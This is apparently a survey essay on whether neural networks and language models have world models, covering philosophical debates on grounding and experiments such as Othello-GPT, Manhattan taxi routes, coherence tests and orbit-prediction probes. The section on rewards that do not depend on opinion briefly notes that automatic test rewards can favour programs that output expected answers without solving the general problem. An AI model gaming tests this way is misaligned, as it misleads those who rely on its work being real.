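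Whether the content is about the world or about beliefs may matter less than it seems. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, specifically understanding, without states directed at the world. A model that tracked engineers' beliefs about bridges would give mostly good advice on them. It would make the same mistakes as the engineers, so ratings from those engineers would not catch its errors.

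### Can pretraining be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can produce content about the world in some limited domains. Like Yildirim and Paul, they appeal to compression, adding that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Their main example is Othello-GPT.

Othello-GPT cannot show whether a network would track the world where the world and the text disagree, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Any state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated pattern in the list of moves, and no real game could separate the two.

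The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objects, finding it odd that post-training, a relatively marginal stage of training, should determine whether a model's states have content when base models are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. Simple animals have states with content, and post-training can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it adds little ability. This reply works if one accepts that training history determines content, which some of their critics do not.

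### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a language model gets its connection to the world indirectly, through the people who rate it. A frog's own survival depends on whether it catches flies, whereas a model receives only a numerical rating of its text from people who have experience of the world. Asking raters to judge factual accuracy doesn't change this, because they still compare the text with their own beliefs.

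Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers' language soon adapts, since "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for some fresh air. It will change only when someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself.

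The Mars case shows that a model can be out of date, but an out-of-date model can still have content. A map of Earth is still about Earth when someone carries it to Mars. A frog's fly detector evolved in ponds, so it wouldn't adapt quickly to Mars either. If the settlers told the model where they were, it would probably stop advising them to get fresh air.

Cojocariu's more serious point is that a frog's detector responds to the fly in front of it and stops when the fly leaves, whereas the facts that shaped a model's weights no longer affect them. He calls the first relation causal coupling and the second causal ancestry. The difference is real, but much human thought also lacks causal coupling, such as a historian's thoughts about ancient Carthage.

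Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "grounding" means. Cojocariu thinks organisms achieve grounding through experience, and language can only coordinate with it. He accepts that no test in language could distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. That makes his conclusion hard to refute, but it also means an experiment like Williams's would not bear on it.

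### Identical networks

Theories based on training history imply that two identical networks can differ in what their states are about. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks this is absurd. He imagines a base model that already works so well in dialogue that fine-tuning leaves every weight unchanged. On the view that only chatbots' words refer to things, the fine-tuned model's words would refer but the original's would not. If people copied both models and shared them online, the meaning of each copy's words would depend on which file it came from.

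Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. They say that if a network's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a trained model, its states would have no content because nothing had selected them. Similarly, a base model that ended up by coincidence with the same weights as a post-trained one would have only whatever content pretraining can provide.

Experiments can show which structure a network uses even if we don't know its history, because identical networks respond identically to every intervention. History matters for deciding when an output counts as an error. People already judge the same sentence differently in a novel and in a witness statement, and it does not seem absurd to do the same for a base model and an assistant.

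Søgaard puts more weight on structure. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries without translated examples by lining up the geometry of word representations from two languages, and they have found similar matches with image models and brain recordings. He takes this as evidence of weak reference, meaning reference to some other representation of the world. He thinks both internal structure and links to a community of speakers can fix what a word refers to, with structure the more natural explanation for colour words and a chain of speakers for proper names.

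These matches do not show whether a model uses the structure of the world or the structure of text. Karkada and colleagues showed that counting words can produce maps and circles, so word statistics in two languages could line up because both reflect the same world. Søgaard also cites studies in which models with a closer structural match performed better. Better training could improve both the match and the performance, so edits that change only the match would be stronger evidence. He cites work by Merullo and colleagues on vector arithmetic that does include edits, but it doesn't compare capitals with word statistics.

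Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole model as something people use to learn about something else, as they use a city map. On this account, norms of use determine what a language model represents, which is a class of appropriate texts defined by its makers. If it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. One of Ruyant's reasons is that many tokens are only fragments of words, and a fragment of a word does not stand for part of a planet. This may be a sensible account of the model as a product, but it doesn't rule out an internal state about planets, because activations are not tokens and a network can combine several fragments into one state.

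### Rewards that do not depend on opinion

When people rate a model's outputs, the facts affect the reward only through what the raters believe. Training on checkable outcomes can avoid this. If a model is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs. A proof checker rejects an invalid step even if every rater finds it convincing. The argument that models only learn what people believe is therefore much weaker for this kind of training. Training preserves internal states that help the model write working programs, and which states help depends on how programs actually behave.

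Training with automatically checked rewards supports the claim that a model's states are about programs and proofs, but not that they are about capital cities. Even for programs, the reward depends only on what the tests check. If a program can pass by giving the expected outputs without solving the general problem, training will favour states that help the model write such programs. An assessor should therefore ask what could have produced the reward, and not assume that an automatic check measures what its designers intended.

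A model that can search the web could answer "Kraków" as soon as a news site reported the move. Its activations would then depend on current events, though still through text, which partly answers Cojocariu's complaint about causal ancestry. But tools also make it less clear which part of the system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the base model, a planning component, the model and tools together, or a loop of actions over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. An experimenter who edits only the model's activations could miss a fact that the system stores in a file of notes.

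Adding images helps less than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that learning to match pictures with their captions gives the states of CLIP, a model trained this way, any function beyond matching. Their own argument about pretraining seems to count against this doubt. Representing the objects in a picture should help a network find the right caption, just as representing the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves. Their point is stronger for systems that attach an image encoder to a language model whose weights stay frozen, since training on pictures then doesn't change the language model. Cojocariu also thinks that images alone are not enough, on the grounds that networks learn from huge batches of data and not from a series of encounters that matter to them.

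The same distinction applies to robots. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Later systems such as RT-2 train the network further on images, instructions and robot actions together. Coelho Mollo and Millière see Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as cases where some internal states persist because they help the system bring about a result in the world. Whether that is true of a system depends on how it is trained. Training that only rewards copying recorded human actions still judges success by what a person did, whereas training that rewards picking up a cup judges it by whether the cup was picked up.

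Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a state shaped by such unusual training might track something useful that people have no concept for. The state would then not be about capitals, word statistics, or anyone's beliefs about capitals. A probe trained on human labels would find only the nearest human category, and the probe's errors might be mistaken for the model's.

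## Testing whether the recovered model is coherent

When researchers edit a square in Othello-GPT's internal board, its predicted moves change to match the edited board, so the network uses that board in the positions they tested. The middle grade of claim about world models, that the system has a coherent account of change, requires more evidence. A system is *coherent* if it treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they lead to different states. For example, it should treat two series of pourings alike if they leave the same contents in the beakers.

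*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known tests of coherence. They use only a model's outputs, so they need no probes or edits.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Researchers often check whether a network trained on a game predicts legal moves. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how little this test can prove. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column.

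A program that keeps no record of the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 would still be right in more than 99% of states if the grid had 1,000 rows. Each column could hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no full column would be (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and every move is legal on those boards.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the game if it predicts exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence. But a nearly perfect score can be misleading, because the few cases the model gets wrong may be the only ones in which the state matters.

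### Telling states apart by what can follow

The tests apply to domains that work like a *deterministic finite automaton*, a finite set of states with a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token. In Othello, the state is the board position and whose turn it is. For a taxi ride, it is the current intersection and the destination.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, says when two sequences lead to the same state in the smallest automaton that describes a domain. Sequences s₁ and s₂ do so if, for every continuation x,

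s₁x is valid exactly when s₂x is valid.

So for any two different states, some continuation is valid from one but not from the other, though it may be long. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that is valid on only one board has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are valid on both.

The *boundary* between two states is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but become invalid at their last token, and not before, when they start from the second. Vafa and colleagues use this boundary in two tests.

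The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state.

The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary with the real one. Recall is the share of the real boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is actually valid after the first sequence but not after the second.

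Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

### An example with four squares

Suppose the Connect-4 grid has only two columns, L and R, and two rows. The sequences LR and RL both leave one disc in each column, and the game can then continue with either LR or RL. A model that accepts RL after one of these openings but not the other fails the compression test on this pair.

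One example of the distinction test compares the board after the single move L with the board after the single move R. Both columns are open on both boards, so the next legal moves are the same. The boundary consists of the continuations RR, LRR and RLR, which are legal after L but not after R, where each would end by putting a third disc in the right-hand column.

Suppose a model accepts RR and LL after L and rejects both after R, but accepts LRR and RLR after either. Three continuations are in fact valid after L but not after R: RR, LRR and RLR. The model distinguishes L from R on only the first, so its recall is 1/3. The model's own boundary consists of RR and LL, but LL is not valid after L, so its precision is 1/2.

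The program that ignores the board would get a perfect compression score because it treats all sequences alike, but its recall would be zero. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a coherent model unless the score on the other is also good.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves in compass directions, such as north or south-west. They trained one transformer on 2.9 million shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another on 31 million paths that were shortest after they added random delays to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

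All three networks looked competent. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origins and destinations were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network really were the shortest. The coherence tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
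| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different states, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state as equivalent. Random walks include many turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take, which probably improved its results. That network also had by far the most training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied routes.

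The compression test is very strict. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and failed the pair if any move in them fell below the threshold after the other route. If each continuation had 40 moves, a pair would have 1,200 chances to fail. If mismatches were independent, a mismatch on about one move in 1,700 would then be enough to fail half the pairs.

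The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.79, and its distinction precision and recall were 1.00 and 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11. They conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold, which is true if coherence means a perfect score, but at 0.01% the random-walk network comes fairly close to one.

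Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They had the networks generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and an algorithm added real streets wherever a route was valid. Where a route contained an impossible move, the algorithm invented a street, choosing the one that let the route continue for longest. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran east but were labelled "north-west", and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they put random errors into valid routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

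The control shows that the network's errors were not scattered at random, but not that the network contained an inaccurate map. The algorithm assumes that every route follows some fixed map, so it would also add a nonexistent street if the network had an accurate map but failed to track its position on it.

Detours did the most practical damage. At each step, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's move with another legal one with a set probability. At 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so a 1% chance per move would affect about a third of rides, which suggests that one forced move was usually enough to ruin a route. (MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes this as closing 1% of the streets, but the experiment changed moves and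 left the map alone.)

The random-walk network handled detours much better. It still produced valid routes every time when detours had a probability of 10%. At 75%, it succeeded in 74% of cases when the detours were random and 51% when each detour was the legal move it had ranked lowest.

### Losing one's place on a good map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. To recover the streets, they trained probes to predict which intersection each legal move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for intersections left out of their training.

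The network also used this information. Beckmann and colleagues selected rides in which the taxi was one move from its destination, and edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. In a sample of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

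Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to find out why the network did badly on the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

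Their explanation is that the network represents over 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. When the signal for the right intersection is weak, noise can make the signal for a wrong one stronger. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map, but they accounted for 57% of the rides in which the network made an impossible move.

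Many mix-ups were harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tended to have similar directions. A network that briefly confused two such intersections could still choose a legal move and then recover its position from its record of earlier moves.

These results make a low compression score much weaker evidence of a bad internal map. But the network's outputs are still incoherent on long, unusual rides, and losing track of position may not fully explain this. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The networks trained on shortest paths did have poor maps. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard in the network trained without delays, and 17.1% did in the one trained with delays.

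Transformers have no built-in reason to merge different histories into one state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention lets a network look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to summarise the past. They add a training objective that requires the network's final-layer activations, together with the next token, to predict the activations that follow. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small random-walk networks, the one trained with this objective encoded the streets better (94.8% against 81.9%), but its compression score was only slightly higher (0.56 against 0.52).

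### Othello-GPT passes

Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. The last column shows the share of games that stayed legal when each predicted move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal move.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
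|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

By these tests, the network trained on synthetic games recovered Othello almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games did not. The synthetic network is also the Othello-GPT in which researchers found the "mine" and "yours" directions. Surveys can give a different impression, as when Millière and Buckner cite the study as support for the view that Othello-GPT has no single, globally consistent way of representing the board. Vafa and colleagues invite this misreading by writing in their main text that they found the same type of incoherence in Othello as in the maps, while leaving the scores to an appendix.

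The championship network could have failed both tests even if it knew the board perfectly. Experts rarely make terrible moves, so a perfect predictor of their games might give a legal blunder a probability below 1%. It might also make different predictions after two openings that lead to the same board, because the order of moves can reveal something about the players. Similarly, a network trained on shortest paths could know the map and still reject a legal turn because it leads away from the destination.

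One way to avoid this problem is to test only whether a model's predictions are legal, and to look for the hardest cases. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) do this for chess by searching for legal games that make a network predict an illegal next move. They argue that, in theory, one can at best hope for a model that generates only valid sequences, not one that generates all of them.

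The detours are fairer to the championship network because it only had to keep making legal moves. It almost always failed, so its low scores probably don't just reflect a preference for some legal moves over others. However, the unfamiliar positions may have caused the failures, rather than the lack of any internal representation of the board.

Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" both leave the same one possible arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The eight models tested scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are now well out of date, and a single error was enough to fail a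 pair, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a model can reliably solve a kind of puzzle and still give inconsistent answers about the situations those puzzles describe.

### A patchwork of local rules

A network can pass these tests even if it works out the board using rules that are sometimes wrong. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* builds on a 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues, who identified a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule ignores the discs' colours, and the move on A4 might have been legal because it trapped discs along another line. When the rule is wrong, other parts of the network have to correct the result.

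The later study searched for such rules automatically by fitting decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of individual neurons. In one of the later layers, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Many of these neurons detect when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal.

When the researchers switched off the neurons for one such line, the probability of the move fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points if that line made the move legal, and by 3.1 points if a different line did. These figures exclude the sixteen squares in the middle of the board. So the rules affect the network's predictions, but the modest difference suggests that the network has other ways to find legal moves. The study also cites evidence of circuits that carry colour changes from one move to the next without following such rules.

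Millière and Buckner call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They distinguish a minimal world model, which preserves structure and affects behaviour, from a globally coherent one, which also satisfies the constraints of the whole domain. They take the heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has a globally coherent model. However, whether a network's states are coherent is a separate question from how it computes them. The synthetic Othello network has a compression score of 0.98, regardless of how many rules it uses to compute its states. The rules in the later layers also describe the state of the board, so they may be how the network uses its model of the board rather than a substitute for that model.

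Othello-GPT's architecture is another reason not to expect a tidy procedure. A person can update a board one move at a time, but the model has only eight layers in which to process up to 60 moves. It works out the board after a move in its middle layers, and its early layers can't use that result when processing the next move, so much of the work has to happen in parallel. Even a neat program would look like a long list of local rules if an engineer turned it into a circuit that checked every square at once.

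Sceptics still have good reason to question reliability, because a network with separate rules for each part of the board can be right about one diagonal and wrong about another. A high average score may hide rare combinations in which the rules conflict. A rule about A4 also wouldn't help with the new squares on a larger board. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues proposed the separate test needed to show whether a patchwork of rules carries over to new tasks.

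People's mental maps are patchy too. Many people think Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is farther west. Nobody concludes from this that they have no mental map of the United States. If a world model had to be perfectly coherent, people would hardly ever have one.

This reply shows that some incoherence is compatible with having a world model, but not that any particular network has one. A driver with a patchy map of Manhattan can usually cope with a closed street, but the shortest-path network could not. Coherence comes in degrees and varies with the circumstances, so researchers should report which histories and continuations they tested, and at what threshold. The random-walk network was almost perfectly coherent when the destination was near but very unreliable when it was far away, so an average would be misleading for both distances.

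## Testing whether the model is carried over to new tasks

The compression and distinction tests check a network's consistency on the task it learned in training. A world model should also help with other tasks in the same domain. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's laws explain those ellipses and also give the force on the planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has also learned Newton's mechanics.

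Their method is to examine the network's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to settle on when it generalises from little data. A few examples always fit many rules, so every learner needs such a tendency. If a network has learned the states of a domain, those states should shape its guesses about new cases.

### The inductive bias probe

Suppose a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and a network has learned to predict its moves (left, right or stay). The state is the counter's position. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. Despite its name, the inductive bias probe does not read the network's activations. It works like this:

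1. Toss a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 sequences of moves according to the positions they lead to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Record the labels that the copy predicts for new sequences.
5. Repeat this for 100 datasets, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy each time.

Vafa and colleagues compute two scores from pairs of new sequences, x and x′:

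Respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here φ(x) is the state a sequence leads to, and m(x) is the label the fine-tuned copy predicts. Coin tosses give two different states the same label half the time, so even an ideal learner would get only 1/2 on the second formula. The published scores are therefore on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. These are the scores four imaginary learners would get if all pairs of positions were equally common:

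| How the learner generalises | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every sequence the same label | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random for every sequence | 0 | 1 |
| Treats positions 2, 3 and 4 as one | 1 | 0.7 |
| Uses the true position | 1 | 1 |

The first two learners have learned nothing about the line, but each gets a perfect score on one measure. The third fails to distinguish three of the ten pairs of positions, so its distinguishing score is 0.7.

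### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score about 0.998, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that method.

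Newton's law for the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its other predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include distance at all.

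The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true states and predicted from the two most similar examples, so a learner with the right variables could do the task. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search will return different, poorly fitting formulas for different samples. The formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it used a different law for each sample.

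The inductive bias probe gave a similar result. The state here is continuous (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers used random linear functions of the state instead of coin tosses. They compared the network with an "oracle", a learner given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

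A planet's orbit doesn't reveal its mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier star. The network therefore had no reason to represent m₁, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the true force at two points in each test system, so that it mainly had to work out the effect of distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The network still failed, this time with the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

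An appendix reports a test of three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows that they failed to recognise where it applied. The models are more than a year old, and five solar systems make a very small sample.

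### Othello and the line

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the line of five positions and to Othello. They tested transformers and four architectures that process a sequence step by step while updating a memory. In each cell of the table below, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights and the second is for one that had first learned to predict moves.

| Architecture | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
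|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Pretraining improved almost every score on the line task. In Othello, it left the transformer's respecting score about the same and lowered its distinguishing score, even though the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Taken at face value, these scores mean that learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer worse at generalising according to the board.

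That is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, which fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions about the board. When the question was whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%, so the transformer had clearly learned something useful about the board during pretraining.

Vafa and colleagues' tables show that networks with better probe scores tended to do worse on these natural questions, which is the opposite of what the researchers say. They combine the two scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and report only the size of its correlation with accuracy, not the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the tables gives the same sizes for the three questions (about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio,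 because its nearly random guesses give it a distinguishing score of 0.99, but the correlations remain negative without it.

The coin tosses may be part of the problem. They give unrelated labels to two boards that differ by a single disc, whereas most useful questions have similar answers for similar boards. A network that represented the board accurately but tended to give similar boards similar labels would score lower on distinguishing between boards. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a network has a model of the board.

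Vafa and colleagues also split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others, and every architecture showed a gap in the same direction. When they fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to generalise partly by which moves are legal next, like the imaginary learner that merged positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also alike in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

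### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure in the orbit experiment on the training set-up. Each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random embedding, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When they trained a linear probe on the embeddings of the original network, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In a simpler task with one coordinate, the quality of the map roughly followed

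1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Twice as many bins would then need about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they call the poor map a deal breaker on the grounds that a network can't work out a force without knowing the distance. The embeddings are only the network's first step, and its position predictions were so accurate that later layers must have made up for much of the disorder in them.

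To solve this, they gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers. At first, small errors built up as the network continued its own predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the predictions much more stable. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every amount of data tested.

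When the network was given 100 earlier positions, it still didn't learn a Newtonian model of the orbit. Linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the network was given just two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 compared with 0.9.

Newton's laws suggest why two positions might have this effect. Over a short time step Δt,

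r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The last two positions supply everything on the right except the acceleration, so a network limited to them has good reason to compute something like the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse-fitting network also made more accurate long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise.

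The evidence that the two-position network uses forces is incomplete. Liu and colleagues didn't edit its activations, and they didn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed. Their task was also easier, with one planet and a star whose mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

### More than one adequate model

There is a good case that the ellipse-fitting network has a world model of its domain. Kepler's ellipses correctly describe a single planet orbiting a star, and the network's activations encode the variables that description needs. A researcher who tested only for forces could have concluded that the network had learned no physics. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited as a way to find out which representation a network uses, because someone must specify the world model in advance.

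Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit even distinguish the same states. For a star of known mass, we can calculate a planet's position and velocity from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. A test that only checked whether a network kept different states apart would therefore not show which description the network used. But the descriptions differ in which quantities are easy to calculate. The force follows directly from Newton's variables, whereas the long axis of the ellipse is one of Kepler's variables and takes some work to derive from position and velocity. The orbit experiment tested quantities that are simple in Newton's terms, so a network that used Kepler's variables would have been at a disadvantage even if it kept all the states apart.

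An experimenter can find out which description a network relies on only by testing it on cases where the descriptions give different predictions. For example, if a second planet is heavy enough to pull the first off its ellipse, Newton's mechanics still predicts the first planet's orbit correctly, but Kepler's rule does not. Neither group tested a network on such cases. Until someone does, a failed test for Newton's mechanics shows only that the network did not generalise in line with Newton's mechanics in that set-up.

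### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned network may no longer contain what the original did. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network before any fine-tuning. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the predictions of the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from the neurons it changed most. The pretraining data covered a wide range of star masses but the fine-tuning data contained only one, and Internò and colleagues think this encouraged the loss of what the network had learned.

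They also found the opposite mistake. Networks trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a linear probe for the energy was off by about 140% on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. The network had presumably learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning, so a researcher who looked only at the fine-tuned version would have wrongly concluded that the original network already could.

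Internò and colleagues go too far when they say that the original orbit network contained Newton's law. Their probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, which is lower than the roughly 0.9 that Liu and colleagues got for the force from their ellipse-fitting network. The tasks differ, but a score like this can't rule out a Keplerian model. The best formula for the probe's readings was an inverse-square term plus a leftover wave, and the probe did badly on Venus and Uranus. Internò and colleagues compared it with a probe on the raw inputs, but not with one on an untrained network.

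A perfect probe score doesn't show that the network correctly predicts how the state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. When they added noise to the part of the system that predicts the next state, probes still read the current state perfectly, but the predictions and the balancing both got worse.

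Fine-tuning can also fail to use a map that the network already has. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a network on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network's activations contained a clear map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning on one kind of question at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also answer the other kinds of question about the new cities, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could only give distances. A network trained with the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the failure.

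Park suggests that a network may use one shared map to answer questions while training stores new facts somewhere else. This is only a hypothesis, because the study didn't edit the map to check that the network used it. If the hypothesis is right, the inductive bias probe could give a poor score to a network that relies on an accurate world model every time it answers.

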